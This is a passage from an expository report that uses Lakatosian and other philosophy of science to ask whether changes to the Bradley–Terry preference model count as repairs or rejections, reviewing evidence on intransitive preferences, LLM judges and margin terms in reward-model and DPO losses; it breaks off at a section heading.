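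On this criterion, a claim is core if it stays fixed throughout the series of theories that we later recognise as one programme. The proposals of Clairaut and Hall are no longer counterexamples, because they count as failed departures from a programme that kept its law.

The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, a friend and critic of Lakatos, objected that historians who lack clear rules for selecting their material can select it arbitrarily. Allan accepts the point and says he has no solution. In Bohr's case, for example, two historians may disagree about what fits naturally into an outline.

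The reasoning is also circular. To find what a series of theories has in common, we must first know which theories belong to it, but they belong to it because they share a core. For example, the law of gravitation stays fixed throughout the Newtonian series only if we end the series before general relativity, in 1915.

Prout's programme shows that the meaning of a hard core can change while its wording stays the same, so a historian who looks only at the wording would miss the change. Chlorine has an atomic weight of about 35.5, which looks like a counterexample. Chemists later learned that natural chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom, with weights close to 35 and 37, which behave almost identically in chemical reactions. Prout's followers had assumed that chemical methods could separate any two pure elements. Ernest Rutherford's school gave up that assumption, and with it the old meaning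 of "pure element". In the 1971 essay Lakatos writes that the programme was carried through, but in the 1970 essay he describes the new meaning as a change in the programme.

Feyerabend's better-known objection concerns appraisal and doesn't affect classification. If Lakatos's standards require scientists to abandon a degenerating programme, they may end one that would have recovered, but if they require nothing, they are hard to distinguish from "anything goes". Lakatos replied that scientists may rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admit its poor record, although he also wanted journals to reject its papers and foundations to refuse it money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still treats the dilemma as an open problem.

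Hindsight is also impractical for preference learning, because most of the proposed changes are only a few years old and their history is unfinished.

### What made the theory intelligible

Having given up the idea of a decision, Allan suggests that cores last because their principles would have explained less if people had modified them in the proposed ways. His example is the inverse-square law, which has a geometrical basis. Whatever spreads evenly from a point is distributed over a sphere of area $4\pi r^2$, so its intensity falls as $1/r^2$. Newtonians already understood light and radiant heat in this way, and they later found the same law for electric and magnetic forces. No surface in ordinary space grows as $r^{2.00000016}$, so Hall's exponent would have fitted Mercury's orbit but made gravity more mysterious.

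People at the time did reason like this. The naturalist Buffon attacked Clairaut's extra term, arguing that a single physical force should follow a law with a single term.

Allan offers this to explain why cores last. Used as a test, it would make a claim core if changing it destroys our reason for expecting the theory's laws to hold. This improves on asking who refused to give up which claims, because it supplies a motive for the refusal that we can examine.

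But a law can be intelligible to one person and not to another. Descartes' followers thought only a push could cause motion, so attraction across empty space made no sense to them, whatever its exponent. The geometrical argument also assumes that gravity spreads out from a body, which isn't part of any of Newton's four laws.

The Bradley–Terry model has the opposite problem, since too many arguments make it intelligible. Someone who derives it from Luce's choice axiom can't replace the logistic function without giving up the axiom, but someone who starts from Thurstone's varying impressions would find a normal curve just as intelligible. We would therefore have to choose a derivation before we could identify the core, and we can't make that choice from the model's predictions.

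### Nesting and surviving prohibitions

Statisticians often compare nested models, where fixing some parameter of the larger model gives back the smaller one. This suggests classifying changes directly: a change is a repair if the old theory is a special case of the new one. If $A(T)$ is the set of possible results that a theory $T$ allows, nesting requires

$$A(T_{\text{old}}) \subseteq A(T_{\text{new}}).$$

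This mark of a repair was formulated for the present question, and none of the philosophers discussed here proposes it. The closest condition in Lakatos, from his 1970 essay, is that a new theory must contain all the unrefuted content of the theory it supersedes, within the limits of observational error.

That condition also makes nesting a poor criterion, because Lakatos imposes the condition on every successful replacement, including one from a rival programme. General relativity ought to fail the nesting test but nearly passes, because it closely approximates Newton's results when gravity is weak and speeds are low. Hall's law passes exactly, because setting $\delta = 0$ restores the inverse-square law.

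Any theory passes this test if it is permissive enough. The formula $\sigma\big(s(x,y,y')\big)$, with a free score for each pair of responses, excludes almost nothing, yet it would count as a repair because it contains every Bradley–Terry model as a special case. Almost any other generalisation would count too. But replacing the logistic function with the very similar normal cumulative distribution function fails the test, because neither the resulting model nor the Bradley–Terry model contains the other.

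An alternative is to look at what a theory excludes. Following Karl Popper, Lakatos identifies the empirical content of a theory with the observations it forbids. One could then say that a change is a repair if everything the core forbids stays forbidden. Let $A(C)$ be the results that are compatible with the core under at least one admissible belt. The condition is

$$A(T_{\text{new}}) \subseteq A(C).$$

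This criterion, too, was formulated for this question. It corrects the main fault of nesting, because a new theory can't pass merely by allowing more. A change can satisfy both nesting and this criterion if it allows everything the old theory did and stays within the limits of the core.

Unlike nesting, this criterion can't be applied until we know what the core is. If the core of the Bradley–Terry model is only the difference claim, a new link function is a repair, because the model still rules out violations of strong stochastic transitivity. If the core also includes the logistic claim, the same change is a rejection, because the model now allows frequencies that violate the product rule.

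A core may also forbid very little by itself. One could reconcile Newton's laws with a great many orbits by assuming enough unseen planets and dust clouds, and the criterion would then admit almost anything.

The Bradley–Terry model does better on this criterion, because the product rule forbids specific patterns of choice frequencies for a single judge whose choices are independent. If the common-judge assumption is dropped, the prohibition's survival depends on whether it applied to individuals or to their pooled votes, so anyone who uses this criterion has to specify which in advance.

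### What later derivations depend on

Another possible mark of a core claim is that the programme's later results depend on it. This criterion, also formulated for this report, resembles the philosopher William Wimsatt's idea of generative entrenchment, that a part of a system is harder to change the more the rest depends on it. To test a claim, we remove it and check which results still follow.

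Newton proved that a uniform sphere attracts bodies outside it as if all its mass lay at its centre. He needed this to move from treating planets as points to treating them as bodies with size. According to Lakatos's 1970 essay, the mathematical difficulties of this step delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. Both this theorem and the result that a single planet moving round the Sun retraces the same ellipse for ever depend on the inverse square, and fail for an exponent of 2.00000016. Judged by its role, the law of gravitation is part of the hard core, so Clairaut's and Hall's proposals to change it count as rejections.

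One could object that Hall's exponent is so close to 2 that both results still hold for nearly every practical purpose. A derivation that fails in principle may still be accurate to seven decimal places. The criterion therefore needs a rule about approximation, and a strict rule would count some harmless adjustments as rejections.

A derivation may also rely on assumptions it doesn't need. For instance, the logistic claim looked essential in the original derivation of DPO until Kallus did without it. A claim can therefore lose its place in the core when someone finds a proof that doesn't use it.

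These problems don't rule out the criterion, because two people who disagree about whether a derivation depends on a claim can settle it by going through the proof, which they couldn't do if they disagreed about what fits naturally or makes sense. They still have to agree on which derivations matter, because different steps of training use different claims.

### The structuralist account

The most exact proposal comes from a school of philosophers who describe theories with set theory. Joseph Sneed founded the school with *The Logical Structure of Mathematical Physics* (1971), and Wolfgang Stegmüller used Sneed's methods to analyse how theories change. The standard account is *An Architectonic for Science* (1987), by Wolfgang Balzer, C. Ulises Moulines and Sneed.

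Their smallest unit is the theory-element, a pair $\langle K, I \rangle$. The set $I$ contains the intended applications, such as the solar system, pendulums and the tides. $K$ is the formal part. It includes a set $M_p$ of potential models, which are all the structures describable in the theory's vocabulary, and a smaller set $M$ of actual models, which also satisfy the theory's laws. In Newtonian mechanics, any assignment of positions, masses and forces to bodies over time is a potential model. It is an actual model only if the forces and accelerations obey the second law of motion. $K$ also contains constraints that connect applications, such as the requirement that the Earth have the same mass in all of them.

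A theory-element $T'$ is a specialisation of $T$ if it keeps the vocabulary and adds restrictions. Leaving aside constraints and links to other theories, this means that

$$M'_p = M_p, \qquad M' \subseteq M, \qquad I' \subseteq I.$$

A mature theory is a net of such elements, with a basic one at the top and specialisations below it. In the usual reconstruction of Newtonian mechanics, the basic element contains the second law, and the law of gravitation and Hooke's law for springs are specialisations for different applications. A repair is then a change that adds, removes or replaces specialisations and leaves the basic element alone.

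This criterion classifies both standard cases correctly. Positing Neptune changes the description of one application and leaves Newton's second law untouched. General relativity replaces gravitational force with the curvature of space and time, so its vocabulary is different. But Clairaut's and Hall's proposals also count as repairs under this criterion, because each replaces one specialisation with another. Lakatos, who put gravitation in the core, would have to call them rejections.

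The disagreement comes from the choice of the basic element, which the set theory doesn't dictate. For the Bradley–Terry model, one could make the difference claim the basic element and treat the logistic and normal curves as two specialisations of it. One could also start with the scalar claim and treat the difference claim as a specialisation, or put all three claims into the basic element. Each arrangement satisfies the definitions, and each gives a different list of repairs.

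A very general basic element also makes repairs too easy. If we place no limits on forces, Newton's second law fits any motion, because we can define the force on a body as its mass times its acceleration. The free pair score $s(x,y,y')$ is almost as unrestrictive. Structuralists can reasonably reply that a basic law guides the search for more specific laws and needn't be testable by itself. But justifying the choice of one basic law over another still requires reasons from outside the formalism, such as the law's role in later derivations.

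### Changing cores and degrees of centrality

All of these criteria assume that a programme has one core. Larry Laudan rejected that assumption in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He agreed that at any time researchers treat some claims as essential to their tradition, but argued that these claims change. Newtonians treated absolute space and time as essential in the eighteenth century but no longer did by the middle of the nineteenth. Each generation may share most of its assumptions with the one before, even though the first and last have little in common.

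If Laudan is right, the same change could count as a rejection of the model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 but a repair of the one that developers use today. This is awkward for Lakatos, who distinguished programmes by their fixed cores. It is less of a problem for sorting current proposals, because we can say which version of the model we are comparing them with.

W. V. Quine's doubt goes deeper, and it starts from Duhem's problem. Lakatos's remedy was to sort out the possible culprits and "devise pinpointing tests", according to notes from his archive quoted in Motterlini's *Reconstructing Lakatos* (2002). In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine had argued that we can keep any statement if we make drastic enough changes elsewhere, and that no statement is immune to revision. He compared our beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. Some statements lie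 closer to the centre than others, but only in the sense that we are less likely in practice to revise them.

Claims differ by degree in how likely they are to be revised, so any line between core and belt would be partly a convention. We might still be able to rank the claims. People have proposed other link functions since Thurstone's time, which suggests that the logistic claim is more likely to be revised than the scalar claim.

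For the Bradley–Terry model, this ranking corresponds to the logical order of the three claims, which doesn't depend on anyone's habits. Whether a particular change abandons the difference claim is a mathematical question with a definite answer. Quine's argument doesn't affect that answer and casts doubt only on calling the difference claim core.

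## Evidence against the model, and what else could be blamed

Frequencies that break the product rule may refute only the logistic claim, but a genuine cycle of majority choices refutes the scalar claim and the other two with it. Researchers have reported cycles among people choosing between gambles, in public votes on chatbots, and in language models that act as judges. In each case, an assumption could also be wrong about who was choosing, in what circumstances, or how many choices are needed to estimate a frequency.

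### Choices between gambles

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky asked Harvard students to choose between pairs drawn from five gambles. Gamble $a$ paid $5.00 with probability 7/24. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less than the one before, with a probability 1/24 higher, so $e$ paid $4.00 with probability 11/24. Students saw the payoffs as numbers but the probabilities only as the black part of a disc. Tversky expected some students to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the higher payoff, but to choose the better odds when comparing $a$ with $e$. Anyone who follows that rule chooses in a cycle, taking $a$ over $b$, $b$ over $c$, $c$ over $d$, $d$ over $e$, and $e$ over $a$.

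Eight of the 18 students showed this pattern in a preliminary session. Tversky invited them back for five weekly sessions, in which each chose 20 times from every pair, with other gambles mixed in so that they would not remember earlier answers. The choices of six students violated weak stochastic transitivity, and by Tversky's test the violation was significant for five. One student chose $a$ over $b$ 75% of the time, $b$ over $c$ 85%, $c$ over $d$ 80% and $d$ over $e$ 85%. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply along the chain, so this student should have chosen $a$ over $e$ 99.7% of the time, but did so only 15% of the time.

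Taken at face value, this refutes the scalar claim for that student. The rule can also apply outside gambles. An annotator might pick the more accurate of two answers when the gap in accuracy is obvious, and the better written one otherwise.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, instead blame the assumption that a person's preferences stay the same. In their example, a student regularly offers his adviser a choice between two of three meeting places, and she always picks the one closer to where she is teaching that day. Over time she chooses $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$, two thirds of the time each. Every choice follows a ranking by distance, but the ranking depends on the day of the week, which the student left out of his tally.

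They therefore suppose that a person has some strict ranking at every moment, and that the ranking may change. If $x$ is above $y$ and $y$ is above $z$, then $x$ is above $z$. So $x$ can lose to $z$ only at moments when $x$ is below $y$ or $y$ is below $z$, which gives the triangle inequality:

$$P(x \succ y) + P(y \succ z) - P(x \succ z) \le 1.$$

The adviser's frequencies only just satisfy it, since 2/3 plus 2/3 minus 1/3 is 1. Frequencies of 90%, 90% and 70% violate it, even though they satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and look much more orderly.

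With this criterion and a suitable statistical test, only one of Tversky's eight students differs significantly from someone with changing but transitive preferences, and it isn't the student in the example above. That student's ranking could put $e$ above $a$ whenever at least one of the four links in the chain was reversed, which could be up to 75% of the time. Changing rankings could therefore lead the student to choose $a$ over $e$ as rarely as 5 times in 20. The student chose $a$ 3 times, which is not significantly fewer.

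Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets that pooled many people's choices. Four violated the criterion significantly, about as many as chance would produce. They then repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 students they had not preselected, using three sets of gambles. Of the 54 resulting data sets, two showed significant violations, both from the same student. The test was reasonably sensitive and detected 77% of simulated violations.

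Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compared the same models using Bayes factors, which measure how strongly data favour one model over another. They found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of Tversky's eight students, and against changing rankings for three. They report that four later studies with similar gambles gave strong evidence against changing rankings for about a quarter of participants. *Risky decision making*, by contrast, counts several attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern as failures. A minority of people probably do choose in cycles when someone designs the options to encourage it, but these studies don't show how often people do so when comparing ordinary answers to prompts.

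Even if Regenwetter and colleagues are right about everyone, their argument supports transitivity but not the Bradley–Terry model, which requires a fixed reward for each option. The adviser's overall frequencies still violate the scalar claim. To keep that claim, one has to apply it to each day separately, either by adding the day to the prompt or by dropping the common-judge assumption for one person at different times.

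### Votes on chatbots

The human data closest to preference learning come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) gives an example where the votes on three early models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-snoozy, violate weak stochastic transitivity, and another where the votes on a different triple violate the strong version. One model still beats each of the others in direct comparison, so the cycle doesn't affect the top of the ranking.

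A single cyclic triple is weak evidence against Bradley–Terry, though. If three models are equally good and each pair receives an odd number of votes, the three majorities can fall in eight equally likely ways. Two of these are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time, however many votes there are. Twenty models form 1,140 triples, and if several models are close in quality, some triples will almost certainly look cyclic.

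A better approach is to test all the frequencies together. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (2025) does this for batches of 5 to 21 models from the same leaderboard. Thurstone's model, which keeps the difference claim but uses a normal curve, fits the top nine models well. The misfit grows with batch size and is significant at 21 models. Nine models form 36 pairs and 21 form 210, so the larger batch is a much stricter test. This result counts against the difference claim only when it is combined with the normal curve, since another curve might fit.

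*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that Luce's choice axiom fails in Arena votes, and examines whether the spread of a comparison varies from pair to pair. One can write such a model as

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(y) - r(y')}{s(y,y')}\right),$$

where $s$ is a positive number for the pair. A reward difference of 1 then gives 0.73 if $s = 1$ and 0.88 if $s = 0.5$. The difference claim is false in this model, but the scalar claim is true, because the response with the higher reward still wins most of the time.

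The Arena data can't show why the spread varies. Similarity between two models may affect individual votes, or voters may disagree about the value of features that related models share. In the second case, the common-judge assumption is at fault.

Leaderboards also combine votes from many prompts to score whole models, whereas $r(x,y)$ scores one response to one prompt. If one model is better at code, another at poetry and a third at giving advice, the models can form a cycle even when the responses to each prompt can be ranked consistently. A cycle on a leaderboard is therefore not direct evidence against a reward model.

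### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model in place of human annotators. It can compare every pair in both orders at little cost, so some of the Bradley–Terry model's assumptions are easier to check.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both old by now, compare answers from 20 models to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard test set. They presented each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the judge's probabilities. In four selected triples of models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, and the rate was highest when all three models were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23% in every triple.

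Position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a particular place, explains part of this. If a judge always picks the first answer, and sees $a$ before $b$, $b$ before $c$ and $c$ before $a$, it produces a cycle whatever the answers contain. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, changing the order of the answers reversed at least one of the three verdicts on more than 96% of instructions. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where changing the order reversed no verdicts. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made cycles more common, so the bias can't be the only cause.

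When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, the cycles between models disappeared, but a smaller discrepancy remained. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, yet it beat Claude 3 Opus 72% of the time, while GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time. Under the difference claim, two models that tie with each other must do equally well against any third model, whatever the link function. Either that claim is false here or the win rates are slightly inaccurate.

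They kept the Bradley–Terry model but fitted it to different data, comparing all models with one another instead of with one fixed baseline. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 81.4% to 85.4% without an adjustment for answer length, and from 95.0% to 96.4% with one. A single score can evidently be useful for ranking models even when the judge's individual verdicts contain cycles.

Later studies also point to position bias and close pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order within 1,120 pairs and found inconsistent verdicts in 25% to 76% of them, depending on the judge. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) finds the bias mostly in close pairs. In the most common non-transitive pattern it reports, a judge finds no clear winner between $A$ and $B$ or between $B$ and $C$, but prefers $A$ to $C$. This pattern doesn't contradict the scalar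 claim, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares 20 models and finds that the more capable ones choose in cycles less often. The correlation between capability and cycling is −0.67 on a set of Quora questions. Excluding the six models with the strongest position bias weakens it to −0.60, and the rank correlation is no longer significant. Some cycles may instead come from changing preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats a model's repeated answers as draws from several transitive rankings, much as Regenwetter and colleagues treat a person's choices.

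### What fitting recovers when the model is false

A developer can fit the Bradley–Terry model to any comparisons, including cyclic ones, and will always get rewards out. Pukdee and colleagues prove what these rewards represent. For each pair, let $p$ be the true frequency with which people prefer one response and $\hat p$ the probability that the fitted model gives. If the two responses always differ, the expected loss is

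$$\mathcal{L}(r) = C + \mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\left[\,p\log\frac{p}{\hat p} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\hat p}\,\right].$$

The expression in brackets is the KL divergence between the true and fitted preferences for a pair, which is zero when they agree. $C$ does not depend on the rewards, and the average weights each pair by its share of the data. With enough data, minimising the loss therefore finds the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average divergence from the true preferences.

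The projection can be a poor summary. In the earlier cyclic case, people choose $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $c$ 70% of the time, but $a$ over $c$ only 40% of the time. If the data contain each pair equally often, the best fit has rewards of about 0.134, 0 and −0.134. The fitted probabilities are 0.53, 0.53 and 0.57, so the model turns two clear majorities into near-ties and predicts the wrong majority for the third pair. Its loss is 0.689, whereas guessing 50% every time would give 0.693 and the true frequencies would give 0.632. A developer who sees only the loss could easily conclude that the annotators were answering almost at random.

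The fit also depends on how often the developer collected each pair, even if nobody's preferences change. If $a$ and $c$ appear together twice as often as each of the other pairs, all three rewards are equal. If they appear together four times as often, the ranking reverses to $c$, $b$, $a$. When the Bradley–Terry model is true, these frequencies affect only how precisely one can estimate the rewards, but when it is false, they help determine the rewards themselves.

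The theorem doesn't cover errors on pairs outside the data, where the logistic claim matters most if preferences are nearly certain. Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show that small changes in such preferences can greatly alter what the model implies for other pairs. Suppose $b$ beats $c$ 2% of the time in two fitted models, but $a$ beats $b$ 98% of the time in one and 99.9% in the other. Then $a$ beats $c$ 50% of the time in the first model and 95% in the second.

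### When the right order is enough

Picking the best of several finished answers requires only the right order of rewards, so the logistic claim can be false without doing harm there. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, go further and train reward models without taking the difference between two rewards. They teach a classifier to predict for each response separately whether it won or lost.

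Their argument relies on the assumption that annotators choose the better response with probability $\xi(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the size of the difference between the two true rewards and $\xi$ is an increasing function with values between 0.5 and 1. Under this assumption, a true reward exists, the majority never favours the worse response, and accuracy depends on the difference between the rewards. These are essentially the scalar claim and the difference claim, with $\xi$ as an unknown link function. The argument shows that developers can do without the logistic claim, but it doesn't apply if preferences are cyclic, because then there is no correct order to recover. It also doesn't determine whose order is correct when annotators disagree.

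It also doesn't cover every way of using a reward. Sun and colleagues mention methods that sample several responses and choose among them, and contextual bandits, where a system makes one choice in each situation. The penalised objective of RLHF is different because its best policy depends on the spacing of the rewards as well as their order, as calculated earlier. Spacing can matter even without the penalty. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so training may improve its answer to one prompt and worsen its answer to another. Whether that counts as progress depends on the sizes of the two changes in reward.

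### Which assumption to blame

Surveys sometimes treat the matter as settled. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, state that human preferences form cycles because different attributes dominate different comparisons. That is one possible cause. Duhem's point applies to the others, because the same cycle could follow from a mistaken assumption outside the three claims:

| Possible culprit | How it can produce a cycle | How to check |
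|---|---|---|
| Pooled judges | People with different rankings vote on the same pairs | Analyse each judge separately |
| Sampling noise | Close pairs fall on the wrong side of 50% | Collect more votes and test all triples together |
| Position bias | An answer gains votes from its place on the screen | Show both orders equally often |
| Missing context | The judge's needs or circumstances change between votes | Record them, or hold them fixed |
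| Forced choice | Judges with no preference must still pick an answer | Let them declare a tie |

None of these requires giving up the idea that a judge, at a given moment and for a given purpose, ranks responses by a single number. A cycle alone is therefore no reason to reject or keep the scalar claim. Someone who blames every cycle on a new hidden circumstance without checking for it is in the same position as Lakatos's imaginary astronomer with the cloud of cosmic dust.

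The most informative data would be repeated choices by one judge among the same three responses, with the order balanced and the circumstances fixed. This design would remove pooling and position bias, and enough repetitions would average out the noise. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (Makur and Singh, 2024) provides a formal test for data with several comparisons per pair. With the other explanations ruled out, whichever condition the judge's choices violated would indicate which of the three claims is wrong.

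A cycle could arise because the judge's rewards changed from one choice to the next, and the triangle inequality can help rule this out. A Bradley–Terry judge behaves like someone who ranks the responses by noisy impressions, so the judge's frequencies always satisfy the inequality. So do the frequencies of any mixture of such judges, provided the mixture is the same for all three pairs. Under that condition, a clear violation would rule out both pooled judges and changing rewards, so it would be much stronger evidence against the scalar claim than a cycle. The frequencies 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 form a cycle but lie exactly on the inequality's limit, so they could come from changing rankings.

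Asking each judge to rank all three responses at once is less work. Raheja and Pochhi cite a result that rankings of three or more responses can identify the hidden types of annotator in a group, which votes on pairs can't do. Rankings are therefore useful for studying disagreement between people, but they can't test whether one person's preferences are transitive, because a ranking can't contain a cycle.

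The main practical obstacle is that the same pair must be judged many times. It takes about 200 choices to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true frequency of 40% from 50% at the 5% significance level. Tversky's students made 20 choices per pair, between gambles that were easy to confuse. An annotator who reads the same two answers 200 times will remember the last verdict and repeat it, so the choices will no longer be independent. Language-model judges don't have this problem if each comparison starts afresh, which makes the decisive experiment much easier to run on them than on the people they stand in for.

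## Margin terms

The usual loss for a reward model treats slight and strong preferences alike because each data point records only which response won. Some developers also ask annotators to rate how much better the winner was. A margin term uses this rating in the loss without changing the rest of the training process.

### What a margin does to the gradient

Write $d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ for the difference that the reward model currently gives between the preferred and the dispreferred response. The ordinary loss on the pair is $-\log\sigma(d)$. With a margin $m$, it becomes

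$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big).$$

The slope of this loss has size $\sigma(m-d)$, which determines how hard training pushes the two rewards apart. Suppose $d = 2$. With $m = 0$, the loss is 0.13 and the slope is 0.12, so the model has little left to learn from the pair. With $m = 3$, the loss is 1.31 and the slope is 0.73, about six times as steep, and the slope doesn't fall to 0.12 until $d$ reaches 5.

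A margin also changes the reward difference that training converges to when people disagree. Suppose people choose $a$ over $b$ 70% of the time, and a developer applies a margin of 3 to every vote. The reward difference that minimises the expected loss is then 3.29, instead of 0.847 without the margin. The two responses keep the same order, but the penalised objective also depends on the size of the difference. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that produces only $a$ and $b$, equally often, the best policy produces $a$ 96% of the time instead of 70%. A larger $\beta$ would undo only part of this, because the margin increases small differences by a larger factor than large ones. For a 90% preference, the difference goes from 2.20 to 5.08.

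### Llama 2's margins and their later fate

The best-known use of a margin is in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its language models of that name. Annotators chose between two responses and rated their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). Meta tried two sets of margins for the reward model that scores helpfulness. Accuracy here is the percentage of test pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score:

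| Rating | Small margin | Large margin | Accuracy, no margin | Accuracy, small | Accuracy, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 3 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| Better | 2/3 | 2 | 66.9 | 67.3 | 67.5 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 1 | 59.8 | 60.4 | 60.5 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 54.3 |
| All pairs | | | 62.5 | 63.0 | 62.9 |

Adding a margin raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points, on the clearest pairs, and by about half a point overall. The larger margin slightly lowered accuracy on the closest pairs. It also pushed the rewards towards two extremes, and *Llama 2* warns that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a shift.

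Meta dropped the margin a year later because it helped less as the amount of data grew, and otherwise kept the same training objective for the reward model (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). That makes sense if the difference claim is roughly true. Responses that win more often get higher rewards even without a margin, so with enough comparisons the model can learn the strength of a preference from frequencies, without ratings.

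Meta kept collecting the ratings but used them to select training pairs instead of setting the margin. Llama 3's annotators still used four levels, and the developers trained on pairs rated "significantly better" or "better" and discarded the closer ones. Lambert notes that training on the strength of preferences has not become standard practice, and that most developers reduce the ratings to a winner and a loser.

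### Scaled losses and margins in DPO

One can also use a rating to multiply the loss. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, proposed the scaled loss

$$-m\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

with $m$ equal to 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A pair with $m = 3$ has the same effect as three copies of it in the data. The slopes show how this differs from subtracting a margin:

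| Current reward difference $d$ | Ordinary loss | Margin of 3 | Loss scaled by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (wrong order) | 0.881 | 0.993 | 2.642 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.731 | 0.358 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.047 | 0.007 |

The scaled loss concentrates on strong preferences that the model gets wrong, while the margin keeps pushing the rewards apart after the order is right. If all votes have the same weight, scaling doesn't change the best reward difference, which is still 0.847 when people choose $a$ over $b$ 70% of the time. If the 70% say "much better" and the 30% say "slightly better", and "much better" votes get three times the weight, the weighted odds become 7 to 1, as though 87.5% had chosen $a$.

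Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model with each loss and tested it on RewardBench, a set of prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the scaled loss scored 92.7. When they made the same changes to DPO, the three versions scored between 52.6 and 52.9 on Arena Hard, a test of the finished language model, with uncertainties of more than two points.

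Later results don't settle whether the scaled loss or the margin is better. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models on each of two datasets. The scaled loss beat the margin in five of the six cases on RewardBench, but the margin won in four of the six on RM-Bench.

In DPO, a margin applies to the difference between log-ratios that stands in for the reward difference. Offset DPO gives each pair its own margin, which, as Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, comes from a separate reward model. SimPO, which Meng, Xia and Chen proposed in 2024, uses one target margin $\gamma$ for all pairs:

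$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right).$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of a response in tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. With $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the slope falls to one half when the tokens of the preferred response are on average about 1.65 times as probable as those of the other. Because $\gamma$ is constant, it does not distinguish strong preferences from weak ones. SimPO also removes the reference policy and averages over length, so it loses DPO's link to the penalised objective. These changes do not depend on the margin, since one can keep them with $\gamma$ set to zero.

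### Estimating the margin

Ratings cost money, and two annotators who agree on which response is better may still use the rating scale differently. Several methods therefore estimate the margin instead. An early example, *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024), adjusts the margin according to the reward model's confidence.

Chittepu and colleagues have annotators compare two preferences and say which is stronger. If the preference for $a$ over $b$ is stronger than the preference for $d$ over $e$, then $r(a) - r(b)$ should exceed $r(d) - r(e)$. The method uses the current value of $r(d) - r(e)$ as the margin for $a$ over $b$. It holds that value fixed during each update, because training could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference.

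Chittepu and colleagues tested this in DPO with labels constructed from existing quality scores, and used two ways of choosing which preferences to compare. Comparing every preference with two weaker ones raised accuracy on test pairs to 80%, from 71% for plain DPO. Pairing preferences at random left accuracy at 71%, but the resulting language model wrote better answers. A separate reward model scored them above plain DPO's answers 62% of the time, compared with 58% for the more accurate model's answers. The researchers suggest that the more accurate model learned weak, noisy preferences at the expense of strong ones.

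*APLOT* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2025) sets margins without extra labels. The margin is large when two responses are similar in meaning and the reward model hardly separates them. The method gives every combination of a preferred and a dispreferred response in a training batch a cost that rises with their similarity and falls as the reward difference grows. It then uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets at low total cost, and sums the costs in the matching to get each pair's margin. With a small model and 40,000 comparisons, APLOT scored 74.1 on RewardBench, against 66.1 for a fixed margin of 1 and 64.5 for the ordinary loss.

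Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025) introduced the act-adaptive margin in *ChARM* for chatbots that play characters. It uses the reward model's remaining ability to generate text. The margin is the model's loss when predicting the rejected response minus its loss when predicting the preferred one, so it is large when the model assigns a much higher probability to the preferred response. *ChARM* reports a 13% improvement over the ordinary Bradley–Terry model at ranking responses. The method also adds training data that an earlier version of the reward model selected, so the margin may not account for the whole gain.

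These methods assign large margins to different pairs. When two answers are nearly equal, Llama 2's margin is zero, while *APLOT*'s tends to be at its largest. The margins used by Llama 2 and by Chittepu and colleagues represent how strongly people prefer one answer, while *APLOT*'s directs training towards difficult pairs. *APLOT*'s higher benchmark score is therefore not evidence about how strongly people prefer one answer.

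### Why a margin is a repair

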